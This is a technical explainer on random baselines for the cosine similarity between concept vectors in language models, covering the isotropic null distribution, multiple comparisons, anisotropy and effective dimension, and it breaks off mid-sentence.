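# Random baselines for the cosine similarity between concept vectors

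## What a cosine between two concept vectors measures, and why it needs a baseline

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal state that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty, French text or positive sentiment. They use these vectors to detect the concept while a model runs, or to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by pushing its internal state along the direction. To compare two concept vectors, they usually compute the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. Whether a cosine is large depends on the values that unrelated vectors would produce, and a random baseline estimates those values. The most common baseline is the rule of thumb that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/sqrt(d) in magnitude, which is tiny in a large model. The rule assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real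 concept vectors often violate this assumption, so their cosine can be many times 1/sqrt(d) even when the vectors are largely unrelated.

### Activations, difference-in-means vectors and probe directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of d numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens and usually keeps the length d the same (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis). A token's list after a given layer is an activation vector, and the space of all such lists is the activation space. In the models that matter here, d is a few thousand (3,584 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4,096 for Llama 2 7B). To get a single vector for a whole text, a researcher can take the activation at its last token. *Do Probing and Steering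 Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) does this at a layer a little before the middle of each model.

One kind of concept vector, the difference-in-means vector, is the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean on examples without it. Suppose that in an invented model with d = 2, two cheerful film reviews have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) at some layer, and two gloomy ones have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference-in-means vector for positive sentiment is (2, 0). Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same method on the chat version of Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For a concept like honesty, they would record the activation on a question such as whether the sky is often blue, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", subtract one from the other, and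 average the differences over 250 questions.

A probe is a linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The list of weights is the probe direction. In the invented model, the first coordinate alone does not separate the reviews, because one cheerful review and one gloomy review both have a 3 there. The weights (1, −1) do separate them, giving both cheerful reviews a score of 2 and both gloomy ones a score of 0. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, gives weights close to these if the researcher puts only a small penalty on large weights (light regularisation).

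The same four texts and the same concept have produced two different concept vectors, (2, 0) from the difference in means and (1, −1) from the probe. They differ because the activations within each group spread out along a diagonal unrelated to sentiment. The probe direction cancels that spread, which the difference in means doesn't correct for.

### The cosine and what it leaves out

The cosine between two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

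cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors (2, 0) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 2 and lengths of 2 and 1.41, so their cosine is 0.71 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Two vectors point the same way if their cosine is 1, are at right angles (orthogonal) if it is 0, and point in opposite directions if it is −1.

The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. For example, (2, 0) and (200, 0) have a cosine of 1, even though adding the second to an activation moves it 100 times as far as adding the first.

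The formula also leaves out what a direction does inside the model, which is harder to correct. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions from a probe-like direction to the difference-in-means vector. They tested each one as a detector and as a steering vector, with the disturbance to unrelated text held fixed. Across three models and two concepts, the best detector ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference-in-means vector. For truthfulness, however, that detector shifted the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference-in-means vector did. A high cosine with a good detector is therefore weak evidence that a vector will steer well.

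A low cosine can also mislead. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors that make a model's written reasoning mention hints planted in its prompt, some by difference in means and others by gradient descent on the wording they wanted. Steering worked reliably in only one of their three models, Gemma-3 12B. There, every cosine between the two families lay within 0.03 of zero, yet the vectors changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts.

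The cosine between two probe directions can be a poor guide to how similarly the probes behave, because it ignores how the data vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well this cosine predicts whether one probe will work on the other's dataset. On eight general language benchmarks in Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 6% of the variance in performance, while a modified cosine that weights directions by how much the data vary along them accounted for 94%. The plain cosine counts differences between the probes in full even along directions in which the data barely vary, where those differences hardly affect either probe's scores.

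### Why researchers compare concept vectors

One reason to compare concept vectors is to check whether a concept has the same direction in different settings. Braun points out in a thesis that if a model has a single direction for gender, the step from "woman" to "man" should match the step from "Frau" to "Mann" and from "femme" to "homme". The same question arises across layers, datasets, prompts and media. For example, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports cosines between vectors for the same concept taken from sentences and from pictures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probe directions had cosines below 0.5. They singled out one exception, the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA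 and Natural Questions, whose probe directions had a cosine above 0.7. A probe fitted on one of these two sets also worked on the other. They concluded that no universal direction for truth exists.

Researchers also use the cosine to judge whether two concepts are the same. A model's agreement with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 reads like its agreement with a correct sum. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) extracted a direction for each kind of agreement from nine datasets. In a Qwen3 model, the cosine between the two directions fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering with one direction barely changed the other behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the two are separate than the cosine alone. For concepts that may be opposites, the reference value is −1. If "is true" and "is false" were two ends of one axis,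 their directions would have a cosine of −1, but the average over 16 models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) is above −1.

### Is 0.15 large?

If two concept vectors u and v from a model with d = 4,096 have a cosine of 0.15, the angle between them is about 81 degrees. The part of v that lies along u accounts for about 2% of v's squared length. In a drawing, the two vectors would look almost perpendicular.

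Papers differ on whether a cosine of 0.15 is large. Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 near-orthogonal, and Vennemeyer and colleagues use similar words for anything under 0.2. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above the baseline once it exceeds 2/sqrt(d), which is 0.031 here, so 0.15 is almost five times the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues apply both kinds of standard within one appendix. They note that a cosine beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from what random directions give, and a paragraph later they describe a vector with cosines of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.17 to three others as aligned with none of them. Both statements are reasonable, because 0.15 is large compared with the cosines between random directions but small compared with the cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 among those three other vectors.

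### Null hypotheses, standard deviations and p-values

Statisticians handle this by defining "no relation" precisely enough that a researcher can generate cosines from the definition. Such a definition is called a null hypothesis, and the spread of cosines it produces is the null distribution. The researcher can then see where the observed cosine falls in that distribution.

One way to judge an observed cosine is to subtract the mean of the null distribution and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed cosine is 0.15 and the null standard deviation is 0.05. If the null mean is 0, the observed cosine is three standard deviations above it. If the null mean is 0.10, the observed cosine is one standard deviation above it, which is unremarkable. Both the mean and the standard deviation matter, and people who quote 1/sqrt(d) assume the mean is zero.

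A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a cosine at least as large as the observed one. It can be estimated by counting. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula for similarity scores in general, and it carries over to cosines directly. Generate K cosines under the null hypothesis and compute

p = (1 + number of null cosines ≥ observed cosine) / (K + 1)

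If 49 of 999 null cosines are at least as high as an observed cosine of 0.15, p is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.05. The added 1 counts the observed cosine as one more draw, so p is never zero, and with 99 draws it is at least 0.01. A researcher who would be equally interested in −0.15 should compare absolute values. Converting standard deviations to p-values takes more care, because three standard deviations correspond to a chance of about one in 740 if the null distribution is bell-shaped, but possibly to a quite different chance if it is not.

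Gröger and colleagues also warn about selection. Someone who reports the largest cosine across thirty layers also has to take the largest across thirty layers for each null draw, because the maximum of many chance values is higher than a typical one.

A tiny p-value shows only that the null hypothesis fits badly. To judge how close two concepts are, it helps to know the cosine between two separate estimates of the same concept's direction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, includes this check because a cosine "needs a scale to be read against". The researchers split ten speakers into two halves and estimated every emotion's direction separately from each half. Anger from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with anger from the other half, and 0.60 with surprise. Both values would be far above any random-direction baseline, but the small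 gap between them is very little evidence that anger and surprise have different directions. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with its nearest neighbour.

### Unrelated in what sense?

How to interpret the cosine between u and v depends on which null hypothesis represents "unrelated", and there are four serious candidates. Under the isotropic null, at least one of the two vectors is equally likely to point in any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. Under the covariance-matched null, the random directions are drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. For the label-shuffle null, the researcher shuffles the labels that mark which examples have the concept, then refits the vectors by the same procedure. The unrelated-concept baseline consists of the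 cosines among vectors for many other real concepts, extracted in the same way.

The choice of baseline can change whether a cosine looks large. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) took one difference-in-means vector from Qwen3-14B, meant to make the model less sycophantic, and measured its cosine with three sets of 320 random directions. The standard deviation of the cosine was 0.014 for uniformly random directions. It was 0.34 for random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most, which is a cruder version of the covariance-matched null. It was 0.58 for vectors rebuilt from the same pairs of examples after flipping the sign of each pair at random. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore more than ten standard deviations from zero under the first baseline, less than half of one under the second, and about a quarter of one under the third. The third baseline uses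 the same data as the original vector, so its standard deviation doesn't apply directly to two concepts with separate data.

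## The cosine between two uniformly random directions

Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for the cosine between uniformly random directions in Qwen3-14B. This value depends only on the number of dimensions, not on sycophancy or how the model was trained. The model's activations have 5,120 coordinates, and 1/sqrt(5,120) is 0.0140. A researcher can also calculate the rest of the isotropic null from the number of dimensions, without running any model.

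### One coordinate of a random unit vector

One can draw a uniformly random direction in d dimensions by sampling d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then dividing the resulting vector by its length. Before the division, the vector's probability density depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely.

Let u be a fixed vector of length 1 and v a uniformly random one. Rotating both vectors together does not change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until u is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). After the rotation, v is still equally likely to point in any direction. Because both vectors have length 1, their cosine is their dot product, which is now the first coordinate of v. The cosine therefore has the same distribution as one coordinate of a uniformly random vector of length 1.

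Each coordinate of v has a distribution symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 because v has length 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Since the mean is 0, this average is the variance. The standard deviation is therefore exactly 1/sqrt(d) in any number of dimensions. For d = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.0156.

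### The exact distribution

Finding the probability of a cosine as extreme as 0.15 requires the whole distribution. The proof in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) derives it by slicing the sphere into thin belts. On a globe of radius 1 with u pointing at the north pole, the cosine between u and a point on the surface is the point's height c above the plane of the equator. The points within a thin range of heights form a belt, and the probability of that range is proportional to the belt's area. Belts nearer the pole are shorter around, in proportion to sqrt(1 − c²), but wider, by a factor of 1/sqrt(1 − c²), because the surface there is flatter and the same change in height covers more ground. On a globe these two effects cancel, so every height is equally likely. Two random directions in three-dimensional space therefore have a cosine beyond ±0.15 in 85% of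 cases.

In d dimensions the belt runs around a surface of d − 2 dimensions, and its size shrinks as sqrt(1 − c²) raised to the power d − 2. The widening factor stays the same. Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine:

f(c) ∝ (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2), for c between −1 and 1

The constant that makes the total probability 1 is Γ(d/2) / (sqrt(π) Γ((d − 1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. At d = 4,096 the exponent is 2,046.5, and a number slightly below 1 becomes tiny when raised to that power. Relative to its value at zero, the density is 0.6% at c = 0.05 and about 6 × 10^-21 at c = 0.15.

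The same curve is a shifted and rescaled Beta distribution, a family that describes quantities between 0 and 1. Let y = (1 + c)/2, which maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1. Then 1 − c² equals 4y(1 − y), and y follows the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. By the standard formulas, y has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4d), so c has mean 0 and variance 1/d, in agreement with the symmetry argument.

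The average squared cosine between random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so Thordsen and Schubert (2020), in *ABID*, estimate how many dimensions a data set effectively fills as 1 over its average squared cosine. By this measure, vectors with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.15 spread out like random directions in about 44 dimensions, even if each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

The squared cosine is the share of v's squared length that lies along u. It has a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) uses this distribution in a proof. The mean is 1/d, or 0.024% at d = 4,096. The 2.25% share in the running example is 92 times that mean.

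### The bell curve and its error in the tail

For small c, the exact density is close to a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and most people who quote 1/sqrt(d) mean the standard deviation of this curve. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the null distribution for text embeddings with 768 coordinates and sets its threshold at three standard deviations, or 0.108. About 0.27% of random pairs have a cosine further from zero than that.

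A p-value from the bell curve can be noticeably too large but never noticeably too small. A theorem in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) implies that the exact density is at most 1/sqrt(1 − 3/d) times the bell curve, which is 1.0004 times at d = 4,096. Far from zero, the exact density is well below the bell curve, and beyond ±1 it is zero while the bell curve is still positive.

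The running example, a cosine of 0.15 in 4,096 dimensions, lies 0.15 × 64 = 9.6 standard deviations from zero. The bell curve puts the two-sided p-value at 8.0 × 10^-22, and the exact distribution puts it at 4.8 × 10^-22. The difference has no practical importance at that size. Anyone who wants the exact figure can compute

t = c × sqrt(d − 1) / sqrt(1 − c²)

and look it up in Student's t distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, which any statistics package includes. Here t is 9.71. *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014) gives the equivalent result for t².

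For four common activation sizes, the table lists the standard deviation of the cosine, the magnitude that 5% of random pairs exceed, and where a cosine of 0.15 falls in the distribution.

| d | Example model | Standard deviation, 1/sqrt(d) | Two-sided 5% threshold | 0.15 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.0361 | 0.071 | 4.2 |
| 2,304 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.0208 | 0.041 | 7.2 |
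| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 0.0156 | 0.031 | 9.6 |
| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B | 0.0140 | 0.027 | 10.7 |

In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs lie within 1.8 degrees of a right angle, compared with 8.6 degrees for the running example.

### The largest cosine among many pairs

These thresholds apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. A set of 1,000 random directions contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. At d = 4,096, about 25,000 of them have a cosine beyond the 5% threshold of ±0.031, and nearly 700 have one beyond ±0.05. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use the fact that any two of these cosines are independent, even if the two pairs share a vector. The counts therefore hardly vary from one random set to the next, and the number of pairs beyond the 5% threshold has a standard deviation of about 150.

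Their main results concern the extremes, such as the largest cosine M between any two of n random directions. If ln n grows no faster than sqrt(d), then d × M² is approximately 4 ln n − ln ln n plus a random term whose distribution they give. For n = 1,000 and d = 4,096, 4 ln n is 27.6, ln ln n is 1.9, and the median of the random term is about −4.0. The median of d × M² is therefore about 21.7, and the median of M is about 0.073.

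Counting pairs directly gives the same answer. A single random cosine exceeds 0.073 with a probability of about 1.4 in a million, so among half a million pairs there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. By symmetry, the most negative cosine is typically about −0.073. A threshold of ±0.083 limits the chance of any false alarm among all 499,500 pairs to 5%.

The number of vectors has to be enormous before chance alone produces a large cosine. Cai and colleagues distinguish three cases as n and d grow together:

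- If ln n becomes negligible compared with d, even the smallest angle in the set tends to 90 degrees.
- If ln n stays at a fixed multiple β of d, the largest cosine tends to sqrt(1 − e^(−4β)).
- If ln n outgrows d, the largest cosine tends to 1.

At d = 4,096, it would take roughly 90 billion random directions to expect a pair with a cosine of at least 0.15, and more than 10^120 to expect a pair with a cosine of at least 0.5. In low dimensions, large cosines can easily arise by chance. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, a cosine as high as 0.615 can be spurious.

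Multiple comparisons therefore don't explain the cosine in the running example. Its p-value is still about 2 × 10^-16 after the conservative Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of tests, 499,500. The correction would matter in a model with d = 768. About seven pairs among 1,000 random directions would have a cosine above 0.15, so a researcher who reported only the closest pair would be reporting noise.

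### What the p-value rules out

People often use this calculation to argue that two concepts are related. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If two concept vectors are unrelated, their cosine behaves like the cosine between two random directions.
2. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine as extreme as 0.15 with a probability below 10^-20.
3. The two vectors are therefore related, and so are their concepts.

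The probability in the middle step is correct, but the opening premise is weak. The derivation rotates u onto an axis, which works however u was chosen, so only v has to be random. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) states the same density for one fixed vector and one random vector. The null distribution would therefore be the same even if u were a perfect honesty vector. The hypothesis being tested is that at least one of the two vectors was drawn uniformly from all directions, independently of the other vector and of the model.

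Hardly anyone believes that two concept vectors are uniformly random directions, because the researcher computed both from the activations of one model. Rejecting that hypothesis confirms what the researcher already knew. Luo and colleagues describe their isotropic directions as a control that "preserves nothing but scale". The hypothesis is plausible in other situations, for example when a steering vector started as random noise and gradient descent may have barely moved it.

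Two unrelated concepts can fail the test. Suppose one researcher builds a vector for French text from French sentences minus English ones, and another builds a vector for sarcasm from sarcastic reviews minus plain ones. In both datasets, the texts with the concept happen to be longer, and the model has a direction that tracks text length. Suppose also that 15% of each vector's squared length lies along that direction, and that the rest of each vector points in a random direction. Each vector, scaled to length 1, then has a coordinate of sqrt(0.15) = 0.39 along the shared direction, so the cosine between them is about 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15. If the sarcastic texts had been shorter than the plain ones, the cosine would have been about −0.15.

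The p-value in this case is still about 5 × 10^-22, and rejecting the null hypothesis is correct. Both vectors partly encode the length of the texts, which has nothing to do with French or sarcasm.

Statisticians use large cosines to test for this kind of departure from randomness. Cai and colleagues propose a test of whether data are spherically symmetric, meaning equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The test rejects symmetry if the smallest angle between two data points is too small. They tried it on simulated vectors with five coordinates, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The test rejected symmetry in 90.5% of runs even though the vectors were independent, because all their coordinates were positive and they therefore pointed into the same corner of the space. In 4,096 dimensions, two independent vectors of this kind have a cosine of about 0.75.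 Language models' activations can depart from symmetry in a similar way, because they often share a large common mean.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures the overlap between sets of directions in a model with 5,120-coordinate activations. The model read identical responses under pairs of contrasting instructions. Some pairs described the writer's character (reckless or careful), some the style and some the topic. The paper reduces each kind of contrast to a set of eight directions. For two such sets, the counterpart of the squared cosine is the share of one set that the other captures. This share averages 8/5,120, or 0.0016, for two random sets. It was 0.182 for the character and style sets, about 117 times the random average, and 0.097 for the character and topic sets, about 62 times.

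The paper still treats character as distinct from both, because about 82% of the character set lies outside the style set and about 90% lies outside the topic set. In advance, it fixed a cut-off of 0.30 for the shared part and required character directions from different subject areas to overlap more than twice as much with one another as with the other contrast. A comparison with random directions could not have separated the three kinds of contrast, because every pair would have passed it easily.

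Choosing a null hypothesis means choosing what to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several options, including re-randomising a network's weights, applying a random rotation to its internal representations, and shuffling the labels. Randomly rotating only one of the two concept vectors gives exactly the isotropic null, because it removes everything that ties that vector to the model. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged and breaks only their link to the concept. It comes much closer to testing whether two concepts are related.

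### Significant cosines can be small

Even if the isotropic null correctly described unrelated concepts, a statistically significant cosine could still be tiny. At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0014. Yet the angle between the vectors is 87 degrees, and each vector's component along the other accounts for only 0.25% of its squared length.

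The same cosine is more statistically significant in a wider model. A cosine c between vectors with d coordinates lies c × sqrt(d) standard deviations from zero, so 0.05 is 1.4 standard deviations from zero in a model with 768 coordinates and 3.6 in a model with 5,120. If a researcher reports only the number of standard deviations, a wider model can seem to have more closely related concepts even when the cosines are the same.

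How much a cosine of 0.15 matters depends on how the vectors are used. A researcher could reconstruct 2.25% of v's squared length from u alone. For steering, the cosine itself matters, because moving an activation some distance along v also moves it 15% of that distance along u.

Whether that movement is large depends on how much ordinary texts vary along u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push of 20 units along v moves the activation 3 units along u. If ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 1 unit along u, the side effect is three standard deviations, and a probe that reads u could easily misclassify the steered text as having the other concept. If the standard deviation is 10 units, the side effect is well within the normal variation.

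## Why activations have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates

The null distribution of the cosine also depends on how much ordinary texts vary along each direction. A model's activations are strongly anisotropic, meaning that they are much larger along some directions than others, and the isotropic null ignores this. Activations can share a large common mean, so that they all lie on one side of the origin, which shifts the cosines between unrelated activations away from zero. They can also vary much more along some directions than others, which leaves the average cosine at zero but spreads the cosines more widely, as if the space had fewer dimensions.

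### A common mean

Write each activation at some layer as μ + e, where μ is the mean over many texts and e is that text's deviation from it. For two unrelated texts with deviations e₁ and e₂, the dot product is

(μ + e₁) · (μ + e₂) = |μ|² + μ · e₁ + μ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The last three terms average zero, because the deviations average zero and are independent of each other. The average dot product is therefore |μ|². The average squared length of an activation is |μ|² + T, where T is the total variance, meaning the variances of all d coordinates added together. If most activations have about the same length, dividing one by the other gives the expected cosine:

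expected cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + T)

Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023) derive the same expression in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*. They wanted to know how similar the effects of two unrelated drugs on cells would look by chance, but the mathematics applies to any vectors.

An early study, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), measured the cosine between the activations of random pairs of words from different sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. By the formula above, an average of 0.6 means that |μ|² is 1.5 times the total variance.

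This changes how to interpret a cosine of 0.15. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates and an expected cosine of 0.6, the variance given by Smith and colleagues works out to a standard deviation of 0.0125 if the deviations spread evenly over all directions. A cosine of 0.15 between two raw activations would then be 36 standard deviations below the expected cosine for two unrelated texts.

Ethayarajh corrected for anisotropy by subtracting the average cosine between random words, measured separately for each layer. In his example, a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that the model hardly responds to context. But if random words have a cosine of 0.99, this word's activations differ more from one another than those of unrelated words do.

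Later work found a common mean in many other models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured average cosines in models of text, speech and images. In every speech model tested, every layer had an average of at least 0.2. Among the vision models, MiT and most convolutional networks were close to isotropic. Godey and colleagues also found high average cosines in language models that read single characters or bytes. One earlier explanation for anisotropy in language models was that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction, but these models have no rare tokens of that kind.

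They also tested whether the length of the mean activation rises and falls with the average cosine from layer to layer. It did for most models that read text as word pieces, but not for GPT-2 or some of the speech models. One possible reason for an imperfect match is that, in the formula, the expected cosine depends on |μ|² relative to the total variance, which also changes between layers.

Godey and colleagues then looked inside BERT's attention mechanism, which compares tokens in spaces of only 64 dimensions. They found that the average vectors on the two sides of the comparison came to point in similar or opposite directions during training, which they call very unlikely to happen at random. The isotropic null is much wider in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so a cosine of 0.15 would be quite ordinary, at 1.2 standard deviations from zero.

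More recent models also have a common mean, and its size depends on the layer and on how researchers extract the vector. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that cosines between random words in Llama models are well away from the isotropic value, rising sharply at the second layer and then falling. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all tokens instead gave an average cosine of 0.453 between the sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.328.

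A very large common mean can also make cosines hard to use, because the differences between texts show up only in the last few decimal places. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how twelve models arrange emotions, using the cosines among each model's emotion representations. The arrangement in the base Gemma-3 1B model correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in the other eleven models, including its own instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes this to anisotropy so strong that rounding errors and similar noise dominate the model's cosines.

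Researchers can check for a common mean with two measures that *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) applies at each layer. One is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of activations. The other is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of an activation. If the activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.77 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.6.

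Most concept vectors don't contain the common mean μ, because they are differences between activations and μ cancels. In the invented two-dimensional model, the means of the cheerful and gloomy reviews, (4, 2) and (2, 2), have a cosine of 0.95, although the reviews express opposite sentiments. Subtracting one from the other removes the part they share and leaves (2, 0). If a researcher skips the subtraction and uses the mean activation on French text as a "French vector", it will have a high cosine with nearly every other activation.

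### Unequal variances and the effective dimension

Subtracting the mean brings the expected cosine to zero, but the variances remain unequal, which affects the null distribution. Let S be the d × d covariance matrix of the vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between coordinates i and j. S has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the data are uncorrelated along these directions. The variances along them are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Their sum is trace(S), which equals the total variance T, and the sum of their squares is trace(S²).

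Take two independent vectors a and b with mean zero and covariance S. Rotating the space does not change their cosine, so we can use the eigenvectors as axes. The variance of the cosine then follows in three steps:

1. The dot product is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d. Each term has mean 0 and variance λₖ², because the average of aₖ²bₖ² is λₖ × λₖ.
2. The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of the dot product is the sum of the λₖ², or trace(S²).
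3. The average squared length of each vector is trace(S). If the lengths vary little, the cosine is approximately the dot product divided by trace(S).

The variance of the cosine is therefore approximately

trace(S²) / trace(S)²

The variance of the cosine similarity between random vectors with the activations' covariance is about one over the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If all d eigenvalues are equal, the effective dimension is d and the variance is the isotropic 1/d. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is k. For the eight-dimensional null that Luo and colleagues used for the sycophancy vector, the standard deviation should therefore be 1/sqrt(8), or 0.35, and they measured 0.34.

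Smith and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. So if both vectors are drawn from distributions with the same covariance, the null distribution's standard deviation is at least 1/sqrt(d). Its exact value is 1/sqrt(effective dimension), so a cosine of 0.15 is more than two standard deviations from zero only if the effective dimension exceeds about 178, and more than three only if it exceeds 400.

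Effective dimensions in language models can be far below those thresholds. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models the size of the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates, and measured the effective dimension of the activations at every layer. It fell to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. The formula gives null standard deviations of about 0.32 and 0.12 for these values, compared with 0.036 for the isotropic null. In such a model, a cosine of 0.15 between two random draws would be unremarkable at any of these layers.

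Neither the number of coordinates nor the model's performance determines the effective dimension. Oskin trained versions of the model in which every layer had to produce usable predictions. These versions matched the ordinary models on three standard measures of language ability, but their effective dimension through the middle of the network averaged about 14 instead of 25.

### One dominant direction

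A single direction with a large variance is enough to widen the null distribution considerably. Suppose that one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space carries a share f of the total variance and that the other 4,095 directions share the rest equally. The formula becomes

variance of the cosine ≈ f² + (1 − f)² / 4,095

If f is 5%, the variance is 0.0025 + 0.0002, so the standard deviation is 0.052. A cosine of 0.15 is then 2.9 standard deviations from zero, down from 9.6 under the isotropic null. If f is 20%, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the same cosine is 0.75 standard deviations from zero.

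These values are approximate because the vectors vary in length. A draw with an unusually large coordinate along the dominant direction is also unusually long, and dividing by its actual length reduces the cosine. The table compares these values with the standard deviations calculated for Gaussian draws without assuming constant lengths.

| Share of variance on one direction | Effective dimension | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, Gaussian draws | 0.15 in standard deviations (Gaussian draws) |
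|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4,096 (all equal) | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 2,947 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 368 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 98 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.95 |

The formula overstates the standard deviation by 8% when the dominant direction carries 5% of the variance, and by 27% when it carries 20%. It is less accurate at lower effective dimensions, where the lengths of the vectors vary more. For Gaussian vectors, the standard deviation of the squared length divided by its mean is sqrt(2 / effective dimension), which is about 7% at an effective dimension of 368 and 28% at 25. Lengths can vary even more in non-Gaussian data, for example if a few activations are many times longer than the rest.

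Smith and colleagues state the same condition, that no single eigenvalue should contribute too much. They tested the formula on simulated vectors with 100 to 1,000 coordinates and randomly chosen eigenvalues, and found a correlation of 0.9995 between the predicted and simulated variances. This is good evidence that the formula tracks the variance across different sets of eigenvalues. But the correlation would be the same if every prediction were too high by the same factor, so it does not rule out errors like those in the table.

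Anisotropy also changes the shape of the cosine's distribution. When one direction dominates, most of the cosine comes from the product of the two vectors' random coordinates along it, and such products have heavier tails than a bell curve. If that direction carries 5% of the variance, a bell curve with the correct standard deviation gives about a 0.2% chance of a cosine beyond ±0.15, while the true chance for Gaussian draws is about 1.3%. P-values from the bell curve are never noticeably too small for isotropic vectors, but they can be for anisotropic ones.

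For these reasons, simulating the null distribution is better than relying on the formula alone. Drawing 10,000 pairs takes little time, and the fraction of pairs beyond ±0.15 estimates the p-value without assumptions about vector lengths or bell curves. The formula is still a useful check on the code. If the effective dimension is in the hundreds and the simulated and predicted standard deviations differ by more than about 10%, the code probably has an error or the draws are not Gaussian.

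### One fixed vector

Often only one of the two vectors should be random. A researcher may have a well-tested honesty vector and want to know whether a new vector is closer to it than chance would allow. Let v be the fixed vector, scaled to length 1, and let b be a random vector with mean zero and covariance S. The dot product v · b has variance v'Sv, which is the variance of the activations along v. Dividing by the average squared length of b gives

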